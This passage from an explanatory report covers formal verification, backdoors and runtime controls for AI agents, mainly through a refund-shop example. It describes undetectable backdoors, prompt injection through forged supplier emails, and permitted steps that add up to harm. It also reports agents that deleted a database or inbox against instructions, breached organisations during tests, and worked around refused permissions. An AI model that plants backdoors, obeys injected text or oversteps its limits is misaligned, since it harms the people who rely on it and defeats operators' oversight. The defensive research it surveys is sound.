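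Proofs also become rarer as the property becomes more demanding. One set of image classifiers was trained to be robust and to make that robustness provable. The classifier built to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value labelled 83.5% of the original images correctly, and the verifier could prove that the label would stay correct under any such change for 66.0% of all the images. For a classifier built to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

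The reliability of a finished proof depends on the software that produced it. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid example. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that rounding can change the verdict on an input very close to a decision boundary.

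### Properties that nobody can write down

The sentence classifiers show a different limitation. One of them concerns medical questions, and its designers wanted to help prevent chatbots from giving harmful advice. A verifier cannot check whether advice is harmful, so the designers chose a substitute. They generated variations of each sentence with the same meaning, used a language model to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting points. The verifier then tries to prove that the small classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

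Such a proof covers only the points inside the box. A rewording whose numbers lie outside the box is not covered, and some points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also assumes that the original label was right and that the language model encoded the sentence properly. The result can still be useful, for example to a company that uses a verified classifier to filter inputs to a larger system.

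The refund shop can state precisely that no payment may exceed $500 without a supervisor, and ordinary code outside the model can also enforce that rule. It cannot write a formula for "treats customers fairly" or "causes no harm". A verifier can check for harm only if someone defines it in terms of the agent's inputs and outputs, but whether a refund does harm can depend on facts that appear nowhere in the input, such as whether the customer stole the account. Großmann argues that human values conflict, change over time and are themselves influenced by AI, so there is no fixed target to verify. He concludes that alignment (making AI act in accordance with human values) is not solvable in general, although he accepts that narrow, well-specified goals can be achieved under restricted conditions.

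### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Even a precisely defined fault can be impossible to find in practice. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key. With it, the company can find a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval.

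One of their constructions works with any classifier and uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If h is the honest classifier, the altered one is roughly

h̃(x) = the company's choice if x contains a valid signature, and h(x) otherwise

As long as nobody can forge signatures, nobody without the key can find even one input on which h and h̃ differ, so the bank could run a billion tests without detecting a difference. This guarantee covers only auditors who see only the model's outputs, since someone who examined the model itself might notice the part that checks signatures.

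A stronger result applies even when auditors have the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honest one, provided that certain problems in cryptography and statistics are as hard as experts believe. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Developers do not train language models in either way. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to larger networks and language models, but it needs a stronger cryptographic assumption and applies only if the honest developer also scrambles the finished model to make it unreadable.

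These results also limit verification. Suppose an honest classifier is robust, meaning that small changes to an input never alter its label, and no efficient test can distinguish it from a backdoored version that is not robust. An efficient and correct verifier cannot certify the backdoored version. Certifying only the honest classifier would distinguish the two, so the verifier cannot certify the honest classifier either, even though it is robust.

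Backdoors that enter only through poisoned training examples may offer the attacker less protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If such an attacker can teach the model to recognise a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognise it too. But the defender first needs examples of the trigger, and finding them may be the hardest part. Kaneko's result applies to reconstructing the trigger of a known backdoor, and does not help someone who is unsure whether a backdoor exists.

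### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, and compares this to people washing their hands without checking them for germs. The method combines the model's answers to random inputs, which avoids querying the model directly on an input that an attacker may have prepared.

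Their simplest example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the defender picks a random number u and calculates

(x + u) + (y − u)

using P for all three operations. The random numbers cancel, so the result is correct if P makes no mistake. If the errors are independent, this happens with a probability of 0.85³, or 61%. The defender repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. With 101 repetitions, the majority is right about 99% of the time, even if P always gets the original question wrong. The defender never finds out which inputs were bad.

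This works because the answer to one addition can be rebuilt from the answers to others. For machine learning, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work if the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain yes-or-no functions, including short decision trees. The assumption concerns only the correct answers, so the methods work no matter how maliciously the model was built, and the defender does not need its weights.

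The shop's written refund policy is a short decision tree, but ordinary code could apply it without a learned model. The shop uses a language model to interpret free-text messages, and nobody has shown that the right replies to such messages have the structure the method requires.

Even when removal works, it would not tell the shop whether its model ever had a backdoor. An audit can find a particular trait, and a proof can settle whether a model has a property that someone has written down. The shop should therefore ask a developer which traits its auditors looked for, with what access, and how often the same methods find such traits in models known to have them. The answers would help the shop judge whether its model has those traits, but would not give it a complete list of what the model has learned.

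## Limits on actions enforced outside the model

Operators can decide which actions take effect even if they cannot predict which ones the model will choose. For example, an agent's payments go through ordinary software, which can block them. Programmers can read and test the software's rules, which apply in the same way whether the model has interpreted a request correctly, misinterpreted it or been tricked.

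*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) describes this arrangement for regulated software development. Each run starts from a recorded state and ends at an exit check with conditions fixed in advance. The model's steps in between may vary, but the result has no official effect until it passes the check. Mandl and colleagues compare results only by the properties that matter to the next step. Two results y and y′ are equivalent when π(y) = π(y′), where π(y) lists those properties of y. For a refund, π might list the order number, the amount and the recipient. Two runs that take different steps but pay $80 to the same card for the same order are then equivalent, while the check has to catch a run that pays someone else.

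### How a reference monitor handles a request

A reference monitor is a component outside the model that every action must pass and that allows or refuses it by fixed rules. Suppose the model outputs a request to refund $80 on order 12345:

1. The scaffold passes the request to the monitor instead of running it.
2. The monitor parses the text into a tool name, an order number and an amount. It refuses unknown tools, missing fields and negative amounts.
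3. It looks up the facts that the rules need in the shop's own database, such as who placed the order, when it arrived and how much the shop has already refunded.
4. It compares the request with every rule that applies.
5. If the rules allow the refund, the monitor records it as pending and sends the payment. Otherwise it refuses, and it may tell the model which rule failed.
6. It writes the request, the decision and the outcome to a log that the agent cannot change.

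Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a monitor of this kind. It decides by one formula:

allow = (some permission covers the action) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no check ended in an error)

Because of the last condition, the monitor blocks the refund when the delivery date is missing or the database is down. It also ignores claims in the agent's messages or in tool output. If a rule requires the customer's consent, the customer must confirm that exact refund through a trusted channel, and each confirmation works only once.

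Software like this is much easier to verify than a neural network. Sankar and colleagues proved that their checking code agrees with the formal definition of its policy language for every possible history of actions. The proof does not show that the rules themselves are right. In their main test, a language model drafted the 45 rules for the three customer-service domains and people corrected them. The proof would not reveal a mistake made at that stage.

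An instruction in a prompt has no such mechanism, so nothing stops a forbidden action if the model requests it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop. The refund policy in the shop's prompt probably makes wrong refunds rarer, but without a monitor the scaffold pays whenever the model outputs a valid request.

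*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports tests of a monitor against malicious instructions in a model's input. With the monitor in place, 2 of 156 attacks succeeded against a small Qwen model and 12 of 156 against a larger one. All the successful attacks were on a single task, in which the attack falsified the content of a report without breaking any rule. The choice of model affected how often this attack succeeded, but not which attacks could succeed.

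### Fewer permissions and closed environments

The principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, holds that each part of a system should have only the access it needs for its task. With a general database password, the refund agent could read every customer's record and change prices. The shop can instead give it a tool that returns only a few fields of the current customer's orders. If the payment tool has no field for a recipient and always pays the card used for the purchase, the agent cannot send money to anyone else, so the shop needs no rule against it.

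Operators often give an agent too many permissions at the start and do not review them later. In their guidance on agents, six cyber agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts, whose permissions the company reviewed only at deployment. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in the workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took those actions. The agencies recommend checking permissions afresh for every request and using credentials that expire when a job ends.

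Isolation restricts a whole program instead of single requests. A coding agent may need to run commands whose effects the operator cannot anticipate in a list of rules. The operator can run them in a sandbox, a closed environment with a copy of the files and no connection to the network, so that a bad command damages only the copy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Isolation is also less suitable for agents that need outside connections. The shop can isolate its agent completely during tests, but the live agent has to reach the payment system.

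### Fixed workflows and shields

In a fixed workflow, programmers decide the order of the steps, and the model handles only the steps that need language. The shop's code could ask the model to extract the order number and the reason for the return from a message, and do everything else itself. The model might still misread the order number, but it could not skip the identity check, because the code would run it. A request to return one item and exchange another may not fit the workflow, in which case the customer would have to wait for a person.

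An agent's runs can still differ when its steps are fixed. Mandl and colleagues cite experiments by Dhage on regulated tasks, in which fixed sequences of states, forced tool choices and output checks had mixed effects. Most set-ups became fully reproducible only after software also validated the model's plan before any tool ran. Some systems go further and use the model only to write a program, which the operator validates and then runs without the model.

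A shield, a technique from reinforcement learning, checks each action that a learned controller chooses and can replace an unsafe one with a safe one. At the top of a staircase, for example, a robot's shield might replace "forward" with "stop". Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, points out that shields require a reliable test for unsafe states and a simplified, finite model of the environment. These conditions may hold for a robot in a known building but rarely hold for a conversation with a customer.

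The shop could still use simple replacements, such as turning every refund above the limit into a call to the supervisor. Lowering an $80 refund to the limit would also satisfy the rule, but it would cheat the customer. Sankar and colleagues therefore search only for replacements that preserve what the user wanted, and prove that the monitor would allow them. The search found a permitted replacement for 88 of 252 refusals caused by a wrong value, usually by sending a refund to the original payment method. It ran on records of finished conversations, so its effect on live agents is unknown.

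### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce if it watches a program's steps and stops the program before a violation. Such a mechanism knows what has happened in the current run. It does not know what the program will do next, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Let P(σ) be true if the run σ is acceptable. An enforceable policy must judge each run on its own and meet two conditions:

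If P(τ) is false for a finite run τ, then P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.

If P(σ) is false, then P is already false for some finite beginning of σ.

The first condition holds because a monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will repair it, since the program might end before that step. The second holds because the monitor has to refuse at some definite moment. Policies of this kind are called safety properties, and each of them says that some bad thing never happens. Applied to the refund agent, the result looks like this:

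| Policy | Can a monitor enforce exactly this? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds $50 | Yes | A single request breaks it |
| No messages to outsiders after reading a customer's file | Yes | The monitor only has to remember whether the agent has read a file |
| Every valid claim is eventually paid | No | However long the delay, payment could still follow |
| Every valid claim is paid within 24 hours | No | This is a safety property, but the monitor cannot stop the clock |
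| Replies reveal nothing about other customers | No | This depends on how the replies would differ if the other customers' data were different |

For the last policy, the shop can enforce a stricter rule that guarantees compliance, such as never letting the agent read other customers' files. Stricter rules also block harmless actions, and a monitor that refuses every action prevents all violations but is useless.

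Ray extends the analysis to agents whose actions, such as payments and emails, nobody can take back. A daily spending limit for each recipient is enforceable with one counter per recipient and day. The monitor allows a payment v only if

spent + v ≤ c

where c is the limit and the date comes from a clock that the agent cannot change. A ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients has the right form too, but software has to guess whether a text contains personal data. The monitor then makes mistakes as well, and for a given quality of guess, the shop can miss fewer violations only by blocking more harmless emails.

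### Bounding the refund agent's losses

Suppose the shop lets the agent pay at most $50 per refund and 20 refunds an hour without a person, and shuts off its payments within two hours of the first wrong one. The loss is then at most

$50 × 20 refunds an hour × 2 hours = $2,000

This calculation does not use the model's error rate, so the bound still holds if the model is updated or if a customer posts a phrase online that gets every refund approved. The bound is a worst case, in which the agent spends the full two hours paying invalid claims at the maximum amount.

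How well the limit works depends on how the software counts payments. If the counter resets on the hour, a fault that lasts from 9:59 to 11:59 falls into three clock hours, so the agent can pay 60 refunds, or $3,000. A counter that always covers the last 60 minutes avoids this. The counter must also include payments whose outcome is still unknown, as Sankar and colleagues' counter does. Otherwise, an agent that repeats a request after a timeout can exceed the limit.

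The two-hour limit holds only if somebody notices the fault. It is safer to stop payments automatically every two hours unless an employee has looked at the latest refunds and renewed the agent's permission. If the employee renews it without looking, the agent can lose another $2,000.

If parallel copies of the agent each have their own counter, the bound no longer holds, and ten copies could lose $20,000. A shared counter solves this only if it checks the limit and reserves the refund in a single step. Otherwise, ten copies could all read "19" at the same moment and each pay the twentieth refund.

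The refund limit fails if the agent has another way to pay out money. If it can also issue gift cards, or finds a password for the payment company's website among its files, the refund counter does not record that money. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that a rule about sending has to cover them all. As a second barrier, the shop can pay refunds from a separate account that holds $2,000 and cannot be overdrawn. This also protects against a faulty counter, but it does not stop the agent from issuing gift cards.

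The bound covers only refund money, so it does not limit the harm an agent does by wrongly refusing claims or revealing a customer's address. It can also delay valid claims. The 10,000 requests a month in the earlier example average about 14 an hour, so a cap of 20 an hour would cause delays at busy times, and a refund for the $80 headphones would always have to go to a person.

### The cyber agencies' advice

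In their May 2026 guidance, the six agencies tell organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping it may carry less risk.

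Among dozens of recommendations, these bear most directly on the refund agent:

| Recommendation | What the shop could do |
|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent, with the fewest permissions it needs | Give each copy its own key, valid only for looking up orders and paying refunds |
| A list of approved tools and versions | Refuse calls to any other tool |
| Isolation, with no write access to logs | Store the monitor's log on another system |
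| Limits on rates and resources | Cap refunds per hour and end very long conversations |
| Human approval of high-impact actions, at points that the operator chooses | Send refunds above $50 to a supervisor, whatever the agent thinks of the case |
| Gradual increases in access and autonomy | Start with recommendations only, then allow small refunds |

The agencies do not rank these controls or estimate how much each one reduces harm. Some of their other suggestions, such as a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, rely on a learned model and can fail on the same cases as the first agent. The agencies also do not say what amount of money counts as low risk. The limits help determine which tasks fit the advice, because an agent that can lose at most $2,000 might qualify, while one with free access to the shop's bank account would not.

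### What the limits cost

Sankar and colleagues measured the costs with five Qwen models, all with 27 billion weights or fewer. They used τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and DTap, which tests whether agents resist malicious instructions:

| Measure | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: tasks solved, refusals without a reason | 72.7% | 68.9% |
| τ²-bench: tasks solved, refusals that name the broken rule | 72.7% | 70.9% |
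| DTap: ordinary tasks solved | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeed | 57.9% | 5.9% |

On τ²-bench, the unguarded agents carried out at least 33 actions that the rules forbade, and the guarded agents carried out none. The 3.8-point loss with bare refusals is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 1.8-point loss with explanations could be. Agents often repeated the same forbidden request when the refusal came without an explanation. They met the missing requirement and then succeeded with the action in 9.1% of cases when they were given an explanation, compared with 5.5% when they weren't.

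Task success collapsed on DTap mainly because the researchers gave agents permission to read data but not change it, so tasks that required a change failed. In telecommunications, where ordinary tasks rarely need changes, agents solved about 75% of tasks with or without the monitor, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4% with it. A shop that tested a read-only refund agent only against attacks would find it very secure but miss that it cannot pay refunds.

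Rules can also improve results. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), small checks before each action raised task success on a benchmark by blocking forbidden database changes that would have made the task impossible to complete.

Checking an agent's actions adds negligible delay if the rules are ordinary code. In *NOMOS* (2026), a rule check took about three millionths of a second. Using a language model as the checker instead required 347 extra model calls over 250 simulated conversations, with no significant difference in task success. Writing the rules takes more effort, and agents may finish fewer tasks when there are more rules. In the same tests, agents solved 42.8% of airline tasks under 16 rules written by hand and 47.6% under 10 that a model had extracted from the written policy. These scores don't measure whether the shorter list let more forbidden actions through.

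### Human approval and habit

Operators often ask a person to make decisions that cannot be reduced to rules. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the tasks it had been given. Participants whose approval was required for every action still approved 40.3% of these out-of-scope actions. They approved 88% of unrequested calls to the airport but only 21% of public posts about the user's travels, which suggests they were not clicking at random. Some may have welcomed the extra help.

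Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". When the assistant then asked about actions beyond its tasks, they approved 66.8% of them. Overall, this group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve each action. Part of the group joined after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison, but an "ask" rule still leaves the decision to the same person at a busier moment.

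The information in the request matters too. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
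| Details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information was associated with fewer unsafe approvals. Unsafe approvals fell further when the information was rearranged, but that drop could be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

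Real reviewers see far fewer dangerous requests than these volunteers did, and may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests and suggests that review can become habitual. The figure alone is weak evidence, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% were safe. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison described by Hyrax, a technology blog, in which people blocked only 13.6% of 1,053 dangerous commands. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic uses its own data to argue for replacing manual review with this classifier, so independent tests would be more convincing. The classifier also missed 11% of the dangerous commands, so it is not a fixed limit either.

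*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

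Approval therefore works best when it is requested rarely. Reviewing all 10,000 monthly requests at 33 seconds each would take the shop 92 hours. Reviewing only the 5% that its rules cannot settle would take less than five hours, and the reviewer would be more likely to read them. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* recommends a fixed budget for approval requests, so that an agent cannot wear down its reviewers.

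### When the limits were missing

In 2025, a Replit assistant deleted a production database against the instructions it had been given. If it had only had credentials for a test copy, or for a database account without permission to delete, the same output would have destroyed nothing of value. The case supports enforcing limits outside the model, because a clear prohibition did not prevent the deletion.

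Disclosures in 2026 cast more doubt on this approach. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic said its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were also taking part in a test. Both developers know more about agents than almost any operator, and they intended their tests to stay away from other people's systems. A limit that is planned for a test but never put in place gives no protection, and people may not notice it is missing until an agent goes past it.

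Agents may also be more persistent than people in looking for a way around a limit. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, and the agent continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the intended boundary. The shop should therefore test its limits from the agent's position after every change. A request for a $51 refund on a dummy order should fail, and so should a connection to an outside address. If the shop misconfigures the first limit, a second one run by someone else, such as the capped bank account, still holds.

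### Permitted actions that add up to harm

Even a correctly configured monitor can allow every step of a harmful plan. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent follows an instruction hidden in a supplier's note and copies the full invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but the request breaks the rule because the agent made the file from the full invoices.

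Rules that take earlier steps into account can catch some of these cases. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes rules about a single action, rules that relate an action to earlier data, rules that also limit the time between the two, and judgements about the meaning of free text. A monitor can handle all but the last. For the shop, a limit of $50 per refund is a rule about a single action, and an agent can get round it by paying $80 as two refunds of $40. Applying the limit to the total of all refunds on the same order prevents this.

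Hossain and colleagues' own monitor, which records which files went into each new file, detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, it cut the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. Harm in the wording of a reply is harder to stop. With Sankar and colleagues' monitor, attacks that worked through the reply alone still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel cases, compared with 41.0% without it.

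The shop cannot list every bad combination of actions in advance. With ten tools, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five calls, even ignoring the details of each call. For example, an agent might change a delivery address, mark the parcel as lost, send a replacement and refund the original, where each step is normal service for some customer. A monthly limit on the total value of refunds, credit and replacement goods each customer can receive would restrict this sequence and many others that nobody has thought of. This works because the shop can add up the money involved, but it has no comparable total for private details revealed or customers misled about their rights.

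## Limits on data flow, and recovery from errors

A monitor that checks only an agent's actions cannot detect whose instructions led to them. Suppose the shop has a second agent that reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices, up to $2,000 each. It receives an email that seems to come from Acme, a regular supplier, saying that Acme has changed banks and asking for invoice 881 to be paid into the new account. If a criminal wrote the email and the agent pays $1,900, it has sent the criminal money using an approved tool within its limit. The refund tool avoids this problem by always paying the card used for the purchase, but an agent that pays suppliers has to be able to name a recipient.

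### Instructions hidden in content

This attack, called indirect prompt injection, works because the scaffold joins the shop's instructions and the email into one sequence of tokens. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, says nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of its text while safely applying them to another part. He compares the attack to SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, but a language model has no separate input for data. Markers around the email are also tokens, and training can only make the model less likely to obey the text between them.

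Newer models often resist known attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 test cases with hidden instructions on each of five models. Without further protection, the attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases with GPT-4.1 and in none with GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5 might still be vulnerable to attacks that adapt to it. Filters that recognise malicious text have the same weakness. If a filter misses 1% of attacks at random, a criminal who sends 100 different emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it.

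### Following a label from the email to the payment

Information-flow control does not try to recognise malicious text. Software labels each piece of data by its source and by who may read it, and restricts what the labelled data may influence or where it may go. When two pieces of data are combined, the result gets the label

(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (min(t₁, t₂), R₁ ∩ R₂)

Here t is the level of trust and R is the set of permitted readers. The result is only as trusted as its less trusted part, and only people who may read both parts may read it.

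For the forged email, the trust labels develop like this:

| Step | Value | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The owner asks the agent to pay Acme's latest invoice | The request | Trusted |
| The agent fetches the email | The email's text | Untrusted |
| A model extracts the account from the email | The criminal's account | Untrusted |
| The agent asks to pay that account | A payment with an untrusted recipient | Refused |

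The refusal does not depend on how convincing the email is. If the agent takes Acme's account from the shop's own supplier list instead, the recipient is trusted and the payment can proceed. The shop must also decide whether the agent may take the amount from the email. A rule in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) blocks a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. Under that rule, the agent would have to take the $1,900 from the shop's purchase order.

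The set of readers protects secrets in the same way. Suppose only the owner and the accountant may read the shop's profit margins, while all staff and Acme may read the email. A reply based on both may go only to the owner and the accountant, so the software will not send it to Acme.

A model's output is harder to label. Software cannot tell which parts of a text influenced what the model wrote, so once the model has read the email, it is safest to treat everything it writes as untrusted. The agent could then no longer pay anyone, even someone on the supplier list. Practical systems therefore keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

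### CaMeL plans before it reads

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one such system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two models. A planning model sees the owner's request but not the email, and writes a short program:

```
email = get_latest_email("Acme")
account = ask_reader("Which account should we pay?", email)
amount = ask_reader("How much is due?", email)
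send_payment(account, amount)
```

A second, quarantined model answers the questions about the email but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value. Before each tool call, it applies the operator's policies, which are small functions that allow or refuse the call.

The email cannot add a step to this program, because the planning model finished writing it before anything opened the email. Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023, but Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could still change the data. Here the quarantined model may return the criminal's account, and the program would pay it. CaMeL's labels and policies are meant to stop that payment.

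CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, while an unprotected agent solved 84%, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). AgentDojo is a standard test with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat systems, where researchers insert malicious instructions.

Later tests found a larger loss of usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper presents a rival system, and CaMeL's code had to be adapted for the comparison. Such results depend heavily on the set-up. For example, the planning model must write its program before it sees any tool's output, so it needs a description of the output's format. Even when Peters-Gill and colleagues supplied these descriptions in a test of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and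 by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

CaMeL's security depends on its policies as much as on its plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL with its policy checks switched off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

Because the plan is written before any tool runs, software can check it first. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the plan into a finite model and check every path through it. They can then reject a bad plan and return it to the planning model for repair. They can also check that every path eventually reaches a required step, such as closing a support ticket. A monitor that watches a run cannot enforce this. Their model simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

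### FIDES and APPA plan while they read

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which hides untrusted data from the model. The model still chooses each step after seeing the previous result, as in an ordinary agent. If a tool returns an email with a trusted date and an untrusted body, the model sees the date and a placeholder for the body. It can pass the placeholder to another tool, or have a quarantined model answer a question about the body.

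Sometimes the planning model needs information from the email to continue. FIDES can then restrict the answer to a fixed form. If the question is whether the email contains an invoice, the answer is yes or no, so a criminal controls only one bit of what the planning model reads. A policy may permit such answers despite that risk while still rejecting free text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed:

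| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Checks stopped every attack on both agents, so the benefit of hiding data is that the agent can do more of its work. Using a stronger model, o1, widened FIDES's average lead over the checked ordinary agent from 8 to 16 points. The security result is weaker than it looks because the researchers labelled a field untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas an operator has to label data without knowing where attacks will come from.

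*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that mainly deals with what happens after a refusal. The system checks each tool call twice. Before the call, it works out the label that the result should have, which matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step. After the call, it checks what the tool returned before the model can see it.

If APPA blocks a call, it lists the permitted ways to proceed. A manager might approve that exact payment once, or a program might remove confidential details from a message. The agent can also start a temporary copy of the conversation, which reads the email and returns only fixed fields, such as an invoice number. The main conversation keeps its permissions because it never contains the email.

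Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on 24 security tasks and 20 longer office scenarios, with several repetitions. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. APPA completed 64–77% of the runs on the security tasks and 87–91% on the office scenarios. When they removed the list of ways to proceed, one model's success on the office scenarios fell from 88% to 35%.

Zero successful attacks in 1,320 runs is weaker evidence than it appears, because the runs repeat 44 task designs. If the design alone determined whether an attack worked, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 7% on the attack success rate, and only for attacks like those tested. In the same office scenarios, FIDES completed 36–46% of runs and let 26–35% of attacks through. But Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves and left out several rules that the scenarios tested, so these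 results don't fairly measure what FIDES can do.

### Where these systems struggle

An agent cannot plan some tasks without reading untrusted text. Costa and colleagues put 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 5% of its office tasks in this group. An extreme case is a request to read a file and follow its instructions. When *The LLMbda Calculus* ran this task on CaMeL without policy checks, the planning model wrote a loop that carried out whatever the file said, which defeated the separation between planning and untrusted text. With checks, such systems tend to refuse payments that a document dictates, even if the owner wanted them, because the labels record where an instruction came from but not whether the owner meant the agent to obey it.

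Plans also become unwieldy when an agent has to prepare for many possible situations. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for operating a desktop computer averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks.

Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a check that compared recipients with an approved list. It looked for fields with names such as "recipient" and "to", but the email tool's fields were named "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the check never ran on an email. Because it blocked nothing, there were no complaints to reveal the mistake. A test call that should fail, like the dummy $51 refund, would have exposed it.

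Strict policies also block legitimate work. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied FIDES's policy in its own software, and the agent completed 33.2% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 83.7% when it had only the benchmark's built-in defence. In the shop, the rule against untrusted recipients will also block payments to Acme when it really does change banks. An employee can then phone Acme on the number in the shop's records and update the supplier list. That is reasonable a few times a year, but with dozens of refusals a day, employees could start approving payments out of habit, without checking.

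Protection can also disappear when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without policies on tool data. One agent read a database containing a malicious instruction, and a second put the result in its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed job applicants' details to an outside address. Keeping instructions and data in separate fields, and preserving the labels between agents, stopped all the attacks in their benchmark. On the maintenance tasks, these changes reduced task success by a further 3.2 points.

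### What the labels guarantee

Information-flow control can guarantee that the agent never pays an account taken from an email without an approval the policy requires. This holds only if the labels are right, the policy covers every tool that can pay, and the checking software works. The guarantee does not extend to everything the email might influence:

| Outcome | Can the rules exclude it? | Reason |
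|---|---|---|
| The agent pays an account taken from the email | Yes | The recipient is untrusted |
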